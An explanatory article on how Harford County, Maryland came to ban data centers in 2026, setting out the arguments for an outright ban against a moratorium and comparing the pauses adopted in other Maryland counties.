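# Harford County, Maryland's ban on data centers

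## How Harford County came to ban data centers

Harford County, a suburban and farming county northeast of Baltimore, banned data centers in June 2026, the first county in Maryland to do so. The turning point came on May 19, when the county council dropped a bill for a temporary pause on data centers. At the same meeting, it voted unanimously to treat a competing bill for a permanent ban as emergency legislation, which takes effect as soon as it becomes law. The council passed the ban 7-0 on June 9. County Executive Bob Cassilly, who had proposed it, signed it the next day.

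The dispute began over a plan to build an AI data center at Mountain Branch Golf Course in Joppa, in the southwest of the county. The course's owner, Bill Vasilakopoulos, wanted the data center, and his neighbors organized against it. Over the next two months, people in Harford took three positions. Cassilly and the neighbors' group wanted a ban. Councilman Jacob Bennett at first wanted a pause while the county studied data centers and wrote rules for them. Vasilakopoulos asked the county to allow data centers under strict standards, and a trade union and the Maryland Tech Council, an association of the state's technology companies, made similar arguments.

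### The county and the terms

Harford County runs from the Chesapeake Bay north to the Pennsylvania border. Its seat is Bel Air. Voters elect a county executive, who runs the administration, and a seven-member council, which makes the laws. Six members represent districts, and the whole county elects the seventh, the council president. Patrick Vincenti was president in 2026.

The county charter sets the rules for passing a law, and the county code repeats them. Only a council member can introduce a bill, so the executive routinely asks members to introduce bills. For example, Vincenti introduced Harford County Council's *Bill No. 23-026* (2023), on warehouses and freight terminals, at the executive's request. An ordinary bill needs a public hearing and then four votes to pass. The executive then has 21 days to sign or veto it, and five council members can override a veto. An ordinary bill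 takes effect 60 days after it becomes law. The warehouse bill became law on October 13, 2023, and took effect on December 12.

An emergency bill must include a declaration that an emergency affecting public health, safety or welfare exists, and must describe that emergency "in clear and specific terms". It needs five votes instead of four and takes effect on the day it becomes law. Five percent of the county's voters can force a referendum on most county laws by filing a petition within 60 days. A petition suspends an ordinary law until voters approve it, but an emergency law stays in force unless they reject it.

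A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. Some are small and serve a telephone network. A hyperscale data center, the kind that companies build for cloud computing and AI, typically draws about 100 megawatts or more. A continuous supply of 100 megawatts would power roughly 75,000 to 80,000 average homes. According to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, a hyperscale facility is typically larger than a million square feet and has at least 5,000 servers.

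A zoning code divides a county's land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. A project whose use is not listed can go ahead if the council amends the code to add that use, or if county officials decide that the project fits a use already listed. Much of the argument in Harford was about the second option.

A moratorium temporarily halts approvals without changing the zoning code, usually so that a government can study a land use and write rules for it. A typical example is the bill that the Howard County Council considered the same spring, which barred the planning department from accepting plans for data centers during the pause or treating a data center as some other approved use.

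### The pause and the ban

Developers had approached Cassilly's administration before most residents knew about it. Cassilly later said that this had gone on for a year and that outside parties had proposed changes to the zoning code. The subject reached the council on April 14, when an industry group gave a presentation at Vincenti's invitation. WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore television station, identified the group as the Maryland Tech Council. Another station's report, republished by the radio station WCBM as *Harford County Council member plans to introduce data center moratorium*, attributes the presentation to a "Data Center Alliance".

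The presenters told the council that AI was only one source of demand for data centers. They discussed new revenue and jobs, and ways to use water and energy responsibly. Tom Sadowski, who heads the Maryland Economic Development Corporation, said that because of action in the state legislature that session, a data center would have to provide its own power and could not leave other electricity customers worse off. Most residents who spoke opposed the idea. Bennett announced at the same meeting that he would introduce a moratorium.

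Cassilly answered with a statement opposing any council legislation "to bring data centers into our county". Bennett replied on social media that nobody on the council was considering such legislation, and asked whether Cassilly was failing to pay attention or trying to mislead the public. Despite the quarrel, their positions were similar at the time. Cassilly's statement also called for "a far better understanding" of possible safeguards before the county considered any data center law, and Bennett was proposing a period of study.

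Meanwhile, rumors of the golf course plan had begun to spread. *Counties scramble to respond to data centers, setting moratoriums, a ban* (Nachman, 2026) reports that Bryan Cornell, who lives on his grandparents' old farm, heard in April that the course behind his property might become a data center campus. He panicked and thought about selling his house. Instead, he and Krissy Flatau, who lives across the street from the course, founded a residents' group called Our Land, Our Home, Our Harford. An online petition, *Stop Data Centers in Harford County, MD*, was posted on April 21 and gathered 5,793 signatures. Councilwoman Nolanda Robert responded to the petition, saying that she knew of the plans for Mountain Branch, thought the site was wrong for a data center, and wanted a moratorium because the county had no rules for data centers.

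Bennett introduced his moratorium, Bill 26-005, on the day the petition appeared. According to the Howard County Council's *Council Bill 31-2026 Fiscal Analysis* (2026), which compared moratoriums across the state, the bill would have stopped Harford from approving site plans for data centers or issuing building permits or certificates of occupancy for them. The analysis notes that the bill set no exact end date, while news reports gave its length as 90 days. As an emergency act, it would have taken effect on becoming law. Bennett said the moratorium would let the county study data centers and write a law to "regulate and control this new industry" before a developer arrived (quoted in Oladimeji, *Harford County weighs 90-day data center moratorium*, 2026).

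Cassilly objected to that purpose. In the press release for his own bill, which Baltimore Fishbowl, a local news site, reported in May, he argued that a pause for writing rules was a first step toward letting data centers in. Once Bennett had said publicly that the county would use the time to draft regulations, Cassilly said, "it became clear that stronger action was necessary". Three weeks after asking for more understanding, he also said that his administration had "carefully researched" what data centers had done to communities elsewhere, and that data centers did not belong in Harford.

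Cassilly submitted the ban on May 8, according to Baltimore Fishbowl, though WMAR-2 News' county-by-county timeline, *Mapping the data center rush*, dates his proposal to May 6. The bill went before the council on May 12 as Bill 26-011, with a public hearing set for June 9. The hearing on Bennett's moratorium was scheduled first, for May 19.

### The switch on May 19

For a week the council had both bills in front of it, and Bennett wanted to pass both. He had lengthened his proposed moratorium from 90 days to 180. It was originally meant to allow time to write rules for data centers, but now it would block them until a law banning them took effect. At the May 12 meeting, WMAR-2 News reported, he said that Cassilly was "sealing the jar" and that the moratorium would make sure the jar was airtight.

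The ban was first drafted as an ordinary bill, so the county needed a pause to cover the time before it took effect. If the council passed the bill on June 9 and Cassilly signed it the next day, it would take effect on August 9. If the council and the executive used all the time the charter allows, it would take effect on September 3. A 90-day pause beginning on May 19 would end on August 17, which was long enough in the first case but not in the second. A 180-day pause would last until mid-November and cover both cases.

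Lauren Arikan, a member of Maryland's House of Delegates, told the council on May 12 that it needed just one bill, a ban passed as emergency legislation. Brian Tawney of the residents' group said the state legislature used emergency bills all the time. Bennett replied that the council had discussed the option and that he had asked its attorney early on whether there was a legal justification for it.

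He had reason to ask, because the charter requires a specific description of the emergency and no developer had a formal application pending. Cassilly's office had said in April that it had received no formal proposals, since the code did not allow data centers, and Howard County's staff still found none in May. The case for urgency therefore rested on applications that might be filed and on residents' alarm about their health and safety, as Tawney described it.

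On May 19, people who had come to testify on the moratorium filled every seat in the Bel Air chamber, and others waited in the lobby. Before any of them spoke, Bennett proposed doing without the moratorium. If the council could turn Cassilly's bill into emergency legislation, he said, "we would no longer need the moratorium bill" (WMAR-2 News, *Harford County Council moves forward with emergency legislation to ban data centers*). The moratorium's one advantage over the ban was that it could take effect immediately, while the ban had to wait 60 days. An emergency ban would also take effect immediately, and it would not expire.

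The council also faced a deadline. Under the charter, a bill fails if the council does not enact it within 45 days of its introduction. Bennett's moratorium bill, introduced on April 21, would have failed on June 5, four days before the hearing on the ban. The council therefore had to either enact the moratorium before it knew whether the ban would pass or let the bill fail.

Giving up the moratorium carried some risk. From May 19 until June 10, Harford had neither a moratorium nor a ban, and relied on a zoning code that, by the county's account, already kept data centers out. Dropping Bill 26-005 also left the ban as the only measure to support or oppose, though some of the speakers that night opposed a ban and preferred a moratorium during which the council would set guidelines (Baltimore Fishbowl, 2026).

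Vasilakopoulos made his case in public for the first time at this hearing. He introduced himself as "the target of this legislation" and asked for more than the few minutes each speaker had. He wanted the council to reject both the pause and the ban and to set standards for power, water and noise. His general manager presented a community benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer would promise the community preserved land, protection for taxpayers and local jobs. Ryan Ambrose of UA Local 486, a pipe trades union, warned that the jobs and revenue would go elsewhere. Many residents thanked the council. Others wanted it to go further and ban battery storage facilities too, or protect the ban from a state override.

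Later in the meeting, the council voted unanimously to add the emergency language to Bill 26-011, and Bill 26-005 went no further. Harford never had a temporary moratorium, although Howard County's staff had listed it among the counties that did.

### The vote and the signature

The June 9 hearing filled the room again, with an overflow crowd outside. Steven Overbay, of the county's economic development office, gave the administration's main argument about electricity. He told the council that one hyperscale data center can use as much power as more than 100,000 homes, about the number of households in Harford, according to CBS News' *Harford County becomes first in Maryland to outright ban data centers*. In testimony read to the council for him, Cassilly presented the ban as his response to the moratorium. He saw no need for a pause, Nachman reported, because the county had already looked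 into whether it could support data centers and concluded that it lacked the electricity for hyperscale ones.

Instead of speaking this time, Vasilakopoulos sent officials a letter, which WCBM quoted in *Harford County becomes first Maryland county to ban data centers* (2026). He wrote that county officials had known about his proposal long before anyone discussed a moratorium. He also complained that the county was passing a permanent ban as an emergency measure without putting its supporting studies in the public record, which he called "avoidance of the very factual review the public deserves". This complaint pointed to a weakness in Cassilly's argument against a pause. A moratorium for research was pointless if the county had already done the research, but residents and council members needed to see that research to judge whether it was good enough.

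Some people who wanted limits on data centers worried instead about the bill's wording. State Senator J.B. Jennings warned that the wrong terminology would shut down "a lot" that should stay open and force the council to revisit the law. Jimmy Paquette, a resident of Havre de Grace, welcomed the restrictions but pointed out that the bill did not distinguish between a hyperscale campus and a small telecommunications site. WMAR-2 News reported in *Harford County Council unanimously votes to ban data centers* that council members were open to changing some of the language later but wanted to pass the ban that night. Vincenti, who had invited the industry presentation in April, called the vote a no-brainer. All seven members voted yes, two more than an emergency bill needs. Cassilly signed the bill on Wednesday, June 10, and the ban took effect.

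### What the law changed

Cassilly had said in April, before the ban, that the county's zoning code did not permit data centers "anywhere in the county". The code did not explicitly forbid them, but his administration read their absence from the list of permitted uses as a prohibition. A later official might have decided that a data center was a kind of warehouse or office. In his press release, Cassilly gave this risk as the reason for an explicit ban, saying that without one, someone might approve a data center "administratively or through future interpretation of the zoning code".

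The ban closes that route. It is "permanent" in the sense that it has no end date, but a future council could amend or repeal it, like any ordinary provision of the zoning code, with four votes and the county executive's signature.

The new provision prohibits data centers in all zoning districts. Paquette (2026), in *Bill No. 26-011 Has Passed. Now Defend It*, a brief for other supporters of the ban, describes it as a single sentence in Section 267-8(J) of the zoning code, with no definitions and no size threshold. He argues that, as written, it covers both a 500-megawatt campus for training AI models and a small telephone switching station. The council was more careful with its 2023 warehouse bill, which added definitions of "warehousing" and "freight terminal" to the code.

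Verizon's telecommunications site on Carsins Run Road, near Aberdeen, shows the difficulty of defining a data center. The site dates from the 1960s. A county zoning examiner who approved its expansion in 2022 called it a "communications station/data center" and cited a definition of "data processing center" already in the code, which is broad enough to cover almost any facility that uses a computer to process or transmit data. The site is a nonconforming use, which may stay because it predates the current zoning rules. Cassilly's claim that the code allowed data centers nowhere is therefore true of new ones at most, and the existing definition gives reason to doubt that "data center" has an obvious meaning in Harford's law. Paquette has drafted a replacement that would ban hyperscale, AI and cryptocurrency facilities by name and allow telecommunications sites that draw no more than 5 megawatts.

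In August, Hines-Acosta (2026) counted only one outright ban in the Chesapeake Bay region besides Harford's, in the town of Warrenton, Virginia. Harford was still the only Maryland county with a permanent ban on September 15, when Bansil (2026) profiled Cornell and Flatau in *How 2 political outsiders led the push for Maryland's first data center ban*. The council members who passed the ban serve until December 7, 2026, and the council elected in November will take over any rewording they have not finished.

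## The case for an outright ban

Cassilly and the neighbors' group came to support a ban for different reasons. Cassilly thought a pause would lead to rules that allowed data centers. The neighbors wanted to keep an industrial site away from their homes, and at first they welcomed a pause.

### Cassilly's argument against a pause

Cassilly read the existing zoning code as keeping data centers out. Bennett's moratorium was meant to end in rules for them, and such rules normally state where a land use may go and on what conditions, so a developer who met the conditions could get approval. A county that wanted no data centers therefore had nothing to gain from writing such rules, and might create a new route to approval. Cassilly said in the press release that Baltimore Fishbowl covered that his administration would ban data centers "rather than creating a legislative pathway for these projects".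 He added that many residents saw the discussion of a moratorium as opening Pandora's box.

The order of events in April added to his suspicion. According to WMAR-2 News' *County Executive proposes legislation to permanently ban data centers in Harford County*, his administration grew concerned because the council had invited a pro-data-center group to speak and then taken up a moratorium.

Bennett's remarks gave some support to Cassilly's objection that the study could end in approval. A week before introducing the moratorium, Bennett said he wanted safeguards so that, if data centers did come, "the benefits outmatch the harms" (WCBM). When he introduced it, however, he described its message to developers as "don't come knocking on our door" (WMAR-2 News, *Harford County Council introduces bill to pause data center development*).

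Frederick County, in the west of central Maryland, is a test of the argument. In June 2023 its county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, began a pause and set up a work group to recommend guidelines for data centers. In December 2025 the county council enlarged the data center zone around a planned hyperscale campus to about 2,600 acres, 1,000 more than the planning commission had recommended. Opponents collected more than 20,000 signatures for a referendum on the decision. Data center companies challenged the petition, and on June 30, 2026, Maryland's Supreme Court kept the question off the ballot, Nachman reports.

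Frederick's pause did lead to rules that allowed data centers, over strong local opposition. However, developers had bought 2,100 acres for the campus in 2021, two years before the pause. Renee Knapp, a council member who served on the work group, said that the county had to write regulations because it already had this very large project. The rules also reduced the land open to data centers, which could previously have been built on about 5,000 acres of industrial land. Harford's code, as the county read it, already allowed no new data centers, so rules could only have loosened the law. That makes Cassilly's argument stronger in Harford than in Frederick.

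The ban does less to prevent such loosening than his argument suggests, since repealing it takes no more votes than amending the old code would have. It does stop officials from approving a data center by interpreting the code to allow one, but its other effects are mostly political. A moratorium would have set county staff to work on rules and led everyone to expect a vote on them, whereas under a ban there is no vote unless somebody proposes lifting it.

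Go Green 2026's campaign statement *It's Time To Ban New Data Centers in Maryland* argues that the public can trust neither the industry nor the politicians who promise to regulate it. It says a statewide ban "does not need to be the end point", but that the state should start with one and admit data centers only if it finds a way to make them serve the public. On this view, a ban is close to a pause without an expiry date, and those who want to build must make the case for lifting it.

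Paquette, who supported restrictions, argues that the explicit ban created a new legal risk. Before the vote, developers had "no legal opening to exploit", and now they have a written law to challenge. Cassilly thought the code's silence on data centers was itself an opening. Both risks can exist, and a more carefully worded ban would have reduced both.

### Our Land, Our Home, Our Harford

Cornell's parents live next door to him, and his daughter lives in the next house over. According to a photo caption in *How 2 political outsiders led the push* (Bansil, 2026), his property covers 17 acres and adjoins a golf course where a hyperscale campus was planned. Flatau feared that an industrial site there would keep her family away, and told Nachman that she "couldn't stand the thought of my kids never wanting to visit me". Tawney, another early organizer, said that he and his neighbors had spent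 their money to live among farms and had not moved there "to be in an industrial park".

The group's Facebook page had 50 members at the end of Sunday, April 19, and almost 1,000 two days later, when Bennett introduced his moratorium. Supporters came to the council chamber that evening wearing green to represent the open land they wanted to keep. Robert said at the meeting that she had met the Mountain Branch developer in her office and explained that the people of Harford opposed the project.

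In the days before the bill's introduction, the organizers were asking for much less than a ban. Tawney said in WMAR-2 News' *'We need real action'*, "We're not trying to stop all data center development" in the county, the state or the country. He wanted developers to choose their sites responsibly. He called a 90-day pause "a great start" and said people needed time to work out which uses of farmland were appropriate.

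The online petition *Stop Data Centers in Harford County, MD* was ambiguous on the same point. It asked people to oppose data centers "in residential areas" and called for finding locations that would not intrude on homes. Yet it also rejected any site where residents' quality of life might "even be fractionally impacted", a standard that few places in a county of suburbs and farms could meet. The petition denied being a "Not In My Backyard" campaign and expressed concern for every community in Harford.

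By May 12 Tawney was asking the council to pass Cassilly's ban as emergency legislation. By August Cornell and Flatau wanted no data centers anywhere in Maryland. Cornell told Nachman he felt that moratoriums just gave counties a chance to allow data centers later, despite residents' opposition. Taylor Frazier McCollum, who campaigns against data centers in Prince George's County, near Washington, felt the same way. Cassilly's ban had given such opponents an alternative that didn't require them to trust how a county's rules would turn out.

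The change matters because the group's first complaint did not require a countywide ban. A rule that kept data centers off farmland and well away from houses would have protected Cornell and Flatau from the Mountain Branch plan. To support a ban in every district, people had to believe either that Harford had no suitable site or that the county would not keep to a protective rule once developers asked for exceptions. Cornell's distrust of pauses fits the second belief, and Frederick's decision to go 1,000 acres beyond its planners' advice gives that distrust some basis.

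### The risk of building and the need for it

Another argument for a ban is that a later council could repeal it if it proved to be a mistake, whereas residents would have to live beside a data center that was wrongly approved. Will Jawando, a council member in Montgomery County, said of data centers that "once it's built and all these things are in place, you can't go back". Even approvals can be hard to reverse. In Frederick, Fitzwater's current pause does not affect projects that already have approval because, she said, the county has no mechanism for taking approvals away.

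Jawando, though, was arguing for a two-year pause. Because buildings are permanent, a county has reason to wait before approving them, but both a moratorium and a ban make it wait. Someone who prefers a ban also needs a reason to think more study would not change the answer. If the jobs and revenue go elsewhere, as Ambrose of the pipe trades union warned, repealing the ban may not bring them back, since a developer who has built in another county may have no reason to return.

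Supporters answered that Harford could afford to lose that revenue. At the June hearing, resident Anne Blocker said that the county was not struggling economically and that, without data centers, young families would go on buying homes there, starting businesses and sending their children to local schools (CBS News). Her point was that Harford's appeal as a place to live already supports its economy, and a data center would put that at risk. Another speaker doubted that a data center would bring much economic benefit, arguing that data centers provide few well-paid jobs per acre and that the construction work would be temporary and might not go to local firms. Cornell dismissed the promised tax revenue as "just another promise of financial prosperity", as Hines-Acosta reported.

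Blocker's argument is good against the idea that Harford must accept a data center to stay financially sound, but weaker against the idea that a comfortable county could still use the money. Brad Young, a Frederick council member, wanted data centers confined to one area, tightly regulated and heavily taxed, so that homeowners could pay less and schools would still have support. Whether that bargain is good depends on how much revenue a data center would bring and what burdens it would place on its neighbors.

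### The county's unpublished research

Cassilly's strongest argument for a ban rather than a pause was that the county had already done the research and found too little electricity for hyperscale data centers. He called it "grossly irresponsible" to allow them without enough power to run them. He saw no way to supply that power without raising energy prices for residents already struggling with some of the highest costs in the country. He also blamed Maryland's green energy policies for making it harder to generate power in the state. If he was right about the shortage, months of further study would only have confirmed it, and county rules on noise or building height would not have fixed it.

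No study finding that Harford lacks the electricity for data centers appears to be public. Coverage of Cassilly's May press release does not name one, and his descriptions of the work vary. In April he said that his administration had been "following closely the national debate", and the research he cited in May was about communities elsewhere. Both are broader than a finding about Harford's own supply. To support such a finding, the county would need figures for how much electricity the local grid can deliver, how much other customers will need and what adding capacity would take. Overbay's comparison with the county's households describes demand but gives no figure for supply.

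Vasilakopoulos complained about this gap in his June letter, and the county does not appear to have answered him publicly. Supporters of the ban could partly answer that a council can refuse a land use because residents do not want to live beside it, and that it needs no engineering study to learn that. The council had also listened to about 46 speakers at the May hearing and another 46 in June.

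That answer does not cover electricity, which was Cassilly's reason for calling a pause unnecessary. Vasilakopoulos said his project would generate its own power, add some to the grid and draw no water from the public system or the aquifer (WCBM). He may be wrong, but a finding that the grid is short of power would not by itself show that. The county's research may or may not have considered on-site generation. Publishing it would settle that, and would help Cassilly's case if the research is sound.

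### Support for the ban and demands to go further

Support for the ban crossed party lines. Cassilly, Vincenti and Arikan are Republicans and Bennett is a Democrat, and all seven council members voted yes. Frazier McCollum said opposition to data centers elsewhere in Maryland was also bipartisan, with people of both parties saying they did not want disturbed sleep or diesel generators nearby.

People with different views on energy could support a ban. Cassilly criticized the state's green policies, and the petition listed solar farms alongside data centers as a threat to the county's way of life. But Angie McCarthy, who chairs Marylanders for Data Center Reform, was also open to bans. Her coalition of 62 environmental and community organizations wants data centers built sustainably, and she told Nachman that a permanent ban might be worth considering where a county and its residents could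 not agree on regulations. The council was unanimous, but not everyone at the hearings supported the ban. One opponent said in June that Harford's residents would still depend on data centers, and that the ban left other counties and states to host them "in perpetuity" (WMAR-2 News).

Some supporters wanted more than Cassilly offered. WMAR-2 News reported that in May some residents asked the council to ban battery storage facilities, but Bill 26-011 covered only data centers. The residents also asked for protection from a state override, which the council could not have granted because a county cannot stop the state legislature from overriding its laws.

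The neighbors' group therefore turned to the state government in Annapolis. Tawney was already talking in May about expanding the group into "Our Land, Our Home, Our Maryland", according to WMAR-2 News' *Harford County neighbors push for emergency legislation to ban data centers*. After the June vote, Cornell called the county ban "phase 1" and said they would regroup to work at the state level. Jennings expected the legislature to take up the issue in its next session.

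Cassilly predicted that other counties would eventually ban data centers too, because the state has so little power to spare. So far, they have mostly chosen to pause instead. Nachman counted 13 Maryland counties with moratoriums in August, and Montgomery's council had just voted to extend its pause from six months to 18. On September 21, Anne Arundel's county council voted unanimously for a 15-month moratorium that exempts expansions of existing data centers (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*). Counties that chose a pause could still adopt a ban later, as Cassilly predicted. Frederick will face that choice soon, since its current pause expires at the end of 2026.

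## The case for a pause followed by rules

Most Maryland counties have taken the approach that Harford abandoned on May 19. They stop approving data centers for a set time, study the effects, and then decide where companies may build them and on what conditions. People who haven't made up their minds about data centers can support this approach if they think the county lacks good rules and a mistake would do more harm than a delay.

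### Bennett's moratorium

Bennett was planning a pause before the golf course dispute began. In March 2026 he posted that he had drafted a 180-day moratorium, similar to what Baltimore City was considering, according to WMAR's *Harford councilman advocates moratorium on data centers* (2026). Cassilly's administration was suspicious because the moratorium followed the industry's April presentation, but Bennett had announced his draft before that presentation.

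Bill 26-005 was meant to stop approvals immediately and give the council time to write rules. In his April reply to Cassilly, Bennett promised a "blanket prohibition" on approvals while the county learned more and set up guardrails (WCBM). Baltimore Fishbowl reported that the bill's backers planned to use the time to suggest zoning classifications for data centers. Howard County Council staff described a study of the effects on the environment, infrastructure and quality of life.

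By mid-May an emergency ban could stop approvals as quickly as a moratorium, and Bennett gave that as his reason for dropping his moratorium bill. But unlike the moratorium, the ban did not require the county to study anything or draft any rules. Bennett had told the council in April that it was in "a rare moment of universal agreement" (WMAR-2 News). That agreement was about keeping developers away for the time being. To write rules, members would have had to say which data centers they could accept, and where, and they might well have disagreed.

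### The warehouse pause of 2023

Harford had taken the same approach to warehouses three years earlier. On April 18, 2023, the council voted 6-1 for Cassilly's proposal to stop new warehouses for three months, with the option of another three, while the county drafted changes to its zoning code. Harford County's *County Executive Cassilly Signs Warehouse Moratorium into Law Following County Council Passage* (2023) quotes Cassilly calling it "a necessary pause as we update our zoning code". Bennett and Vincenti both voted for it.

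In October the council voted 5-2 to pass a law limiting warehouses to 250,000 square feet, more than four football fields. Cassilly had proposed that limit too. The vote followed what he described as six months of work with council members and other interested parties. He said the law "more fairly balances the property rights of landowners" with the rights of surrounding communities (Harford County, 2023).

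Warehouses therefore stayed legal in Harford, but only up to a certain size. Supporters of a data center ban feared this kind of result, because developers could still build within the limit. Bennett and others who wanted a pause could see it as a success, because the county had gained a limit within months.

Harford already allowed warehouses, however, so a cap restricted what developers could build, whereas any rule admitting data centers would have loosened the code as the county read it. So Cassilly could favor a pause on warehouses in 2023 and oppose one on data centers in 2026 without contradicting himself.

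Still, the warehouse law shows that an executive who dislikes a land use can strongly influence the rules for it. Cassilly could have proposed a low limit for data centers too. A cap of 250,000 square feet on a whole site would rule out a typical hyperscale facility, which covers more than a million, but allow smaller buildings. Floor area is a poor guide to how much electricity a data center uses, so a county worried about its power supply would do better to set the limit in megawatts.

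A pause can also expire before the rules meant to follow it take effect. If the warehouse pause began when Cassilly signed it on April 19 and ran for the full six months, it ended around October 19. The cap took effect on December 12, so neither would have been in force for almost eight weeks. Bennett's longer moratorium was meant to prevent a similar gap before the data center ban took effect.

### What other counties have done

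Nachman counted 13 counties with moratoriums on August 10. Calvert County, in southern Maryland, adopted one eight days later, and Anne Arundel County, south of Baltimore, followed in the fall. This brought the total to at least 15 by early December 2026, in a state with 23 counties and the independent city of Baltimore. Talbot County, on the Eastern Shore, held a public hearing on September 8 on the 12-month pause proposed in *A Resolution to Adopt a Temporary Moratorium* (2026), and would add to the total if its council adopted it.

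No other Maryland county appears to have followed Harford with a permanent ban. Governor Wes Moore proposed statewide regulations in September without a ban or a pause (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*).

The table compares eight of the county pauses in the order in which the current round began.

| County | Adopted | Length | Legal form | Exemptions | Purpose |
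|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore County | February 2026, extended September 22 | To the end of 2027 | Council bill | None reported | Planning Board study, then new zoning rules |
| Howard | June 1, 2026 | To November 2, 2027, at the latest | Council bill | State and local government bodies; changes to approved plans | Task force report within a year, then zoning changes |
| Montgomery | June 2026, replaced by a bill passed July 28 | Six months, then 18 | Executive order, then council bill | Sites under 25 megawatts, which fall outside the county's definition | Rules on where and how to build |
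| Frederick | July 1, 2026 | To the end of 2026 | Executive order | Projects already approved | Time to answer residents' concerns and consider a state study |
| Prince George's | July 2026, after an executive pause in September 2025 | Up to two years | Council resolution | None reported | Law on zoning, siting and construction |
| Worcester | July 21, 2026 | 12 months, unless rescinded sooner | Commissioners' resolution | None for pending applications | Zoning rules for data centers and cable landing stations |
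| Calvert | August 18, 2026 | Six months | Commissioners' vote | None reported | Time for research and new restrictions |
| Anne Arundel | October 5, 2026, in force November 26 | To January 31, 2028, at the latest | Council bill | Plans already filed; later phases of existing sites | Work group report within 10 months, then comprehensive rules |

A pause's legal form affects how well it withstands challenges. A county executive can issue an order quickly, but a developer may appeal it. Atmosphere Data Centers, which wants to build in Dickerson, in rural Montgomery County, appealed the county's six-month order, arguing that County Executive Marc Elrich had overstepped his authority. The council then passed its 18-month moratorium through the full legislative process, with public hearings. Council President Natali Fani-González told The Banner, "They can't appeal it."

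Most local governments in Virginia could not do the same, because they have only the powers that the state grants them, while Maryland counties have home-rule powers. Loudoun County's attorney told the county board that moratoriums there are legal only in narrow circumstances, according to the law firm Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*.

A pause's exemptions matter as much as its length. Worcester, on the Atlantic coast, put even pending applications on hold (Worcester County, 2026). Frederick's pause exempts the large campus that caused most of the argument there. Calvert had no data centers when it acted, but The Daily Record's *Southern MD county finds itself in the middle* (2026) describes two big proposals it faced: an Amazon Web Services campus on 2,000 acres and a project on land intended for a public park. In May, a Calvert commissioner proposed a two-year pause.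 Hines-Acosta reported that by the time the county settled on six months, the Amazon project had been rejected and three commissioners had lost their bids for re-election.

Many of the officials behind these pauses expect to allow data centers afterward. Christiana Rigby, who sponsored Howard's bill, said "We're not looking at just a ban for a ban's sake" and said the task was to decide how and where the county would have data centers (The Banner). She thought data centers would probably be important in redeveloping one business district. Howard County Council's *S.M.A.R.T. (Strategic Moratorium for Assessing Responsible Technology) Siting Act* (2026) states that the county does not intend a permanent prohibition. Elrich, in Montgomery, said of data centers that it was "possible to do them right".

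Cornell was therefore right that a moratorium often leads to permission. But some officials voted for pauses because they could not get a ban. Krystal Oriadha, who chairs the Prince George's council and sponsored its two-year pause, said she had always supported a full ban and that the pause "was what the council could agree on" (Azha, in *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development*). For her, the pause stopped new projects while keeping a ban possible.

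Montgomery came closest to Harford's law. In July three council members proposed defining hyperscale data centers as a land use and prohibiting them in every zone until the county wrote full rules (Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles 2026, *Data Center Legislation*). The council passed a similar zoning bill the same month. Like Harford's ban, it bars large data centers throughout the county, but its threshold is 25 megawatts, so it would not cover a small telephone switching station. Montgomery's council also expects to replace the ban with rules, while Harford's has not committed to doing so.

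### Why Anne Arundel chose a pause

Anne Arundel County's council first considered a ban. A bill introduced on July 20 would have removed data centers from every zoning category that allowed them, according to the county's *Fiscal Note* (2026). Council member Nathan Volke promoted the ban during the summer. On September 21 the council amended the bill to replace the ban with a moratorium, and it passed the amended bill on October 5. Press reports called the moratorium a 15-month pause, but it will last a little over 14 months, from November 26, 2026 to January 31, 2028, unless the county adopts new rules sooner.

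The Anne Arundel County Council gave its reasons in the preamble to *Bill No. 63-26* (2026). The county had written its existing rules before the current growth in demand, and it wanted time to do research, consult residents and develop standards. The council also cited the other Maryland counties that had paused. These are good reasons to wait, but they do not fully explain why the council, which had introduced a ban in July, no longer wanted one in September.

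Two features of Anne Arundel County may help explain why it did not ban data centers. It already had data centers and allowed more in all its industrial districts, so a ban would have stopped landowners from doing something they were allowed to do. By Harford's reading, its own ban did not do this. Anne Arundel is also home to the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, and Gellman (2026), in *Can the county home to the NSA and US Cyber Command*, pointed out that a county ban would not have stopped the federal government from building data centers there.

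The moratorium makes a quick return to a ban difficult. While it lasts, the council may consider data center zoning only in an acute emergency or on the recommendation of a work group. Each council member appoints one person to the group, the county executive appoints four, and staff from five county offices also take part. The group's report is due by late September 2027, which leaves the council about four months to act on it. The moratorium bill also ended a property tax reduction for data centers.

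### What the finished studies recommended

Prince George's County set up a task force in early 2025 in response to a proposal for 4.1 million square feet of data centers on the site of the former Landover Mall. Its members included elected officials, environmental advocates, unions and industry representatives. In its final report that November, the task force recommended community input on permits, community benefits agreements, and zoning that keeps data centers away from neighborhoods and environmentally sensitive land (Azha).

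Baltimore County produced more detailed proposals. Its moratorium required the Planning Board to study electricity and water use, tax revenue, property values and jobs, and to compare data centers with other uses of similar size. A county task force presented a 51-page draft in July 2026. According to The Banner's (2026) summary, the draft recommended limiting data centers mainly to industrial areas and prohibiting them on farmland and within 750 feet of homes. Developers would have to show that utilities had enough capacity, hold an extra public meeting and sign an agreement on reducing environmental harm. They would lose access to county financial incentives, and every project would need a discretionary review.

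Both groups recommended limits and conditions rather than a ban. That supports Cassilly's view that a study in Harford would probably have ended in permission of some kind. But the Baltimore County draft shows how restrictive permission can be. Applied in Harford, it might well have kept a data center off Mountain Branch, which has farmland beside it and a house across the street, though that would depend largely on the site's zoning, and part of the golf course may be more than 750 feet from any home. Such rules would at least have addressed Cornell and Flatau's first complaints.

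Baltimore City is considering a looser approach during its own one-year pause. A bill before the city council would require a conditional use permit for each data center and an assessment of its effects on health equity (CBS News, *Baltimore residents push back on proposed data center bill*, 2026).

A pause can also end in a ban on all but the smallest data centers. Groton, Connecticut, put a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*.

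### Whether a pause only delays the decision

Business groups and opponents of data centers have both complained that pauses delay a choice counties could make now. Alexander Austin, head of the Prince George's County Chamber of Commerce, told the council that it had "spent an enormous amount of time studying the issue" and that two more years was too long (The Banner). In Howard County, the Maryland Tech Council and NAIOP Maryland, a commercial real estate group, agreed that the county should develop a policy but saw no need to stop applications in the meantime. NAIOP's Tom Ballentine warned that a blanket moratorium sends the market a negative signal that the county might find hard to reverse after the pause.

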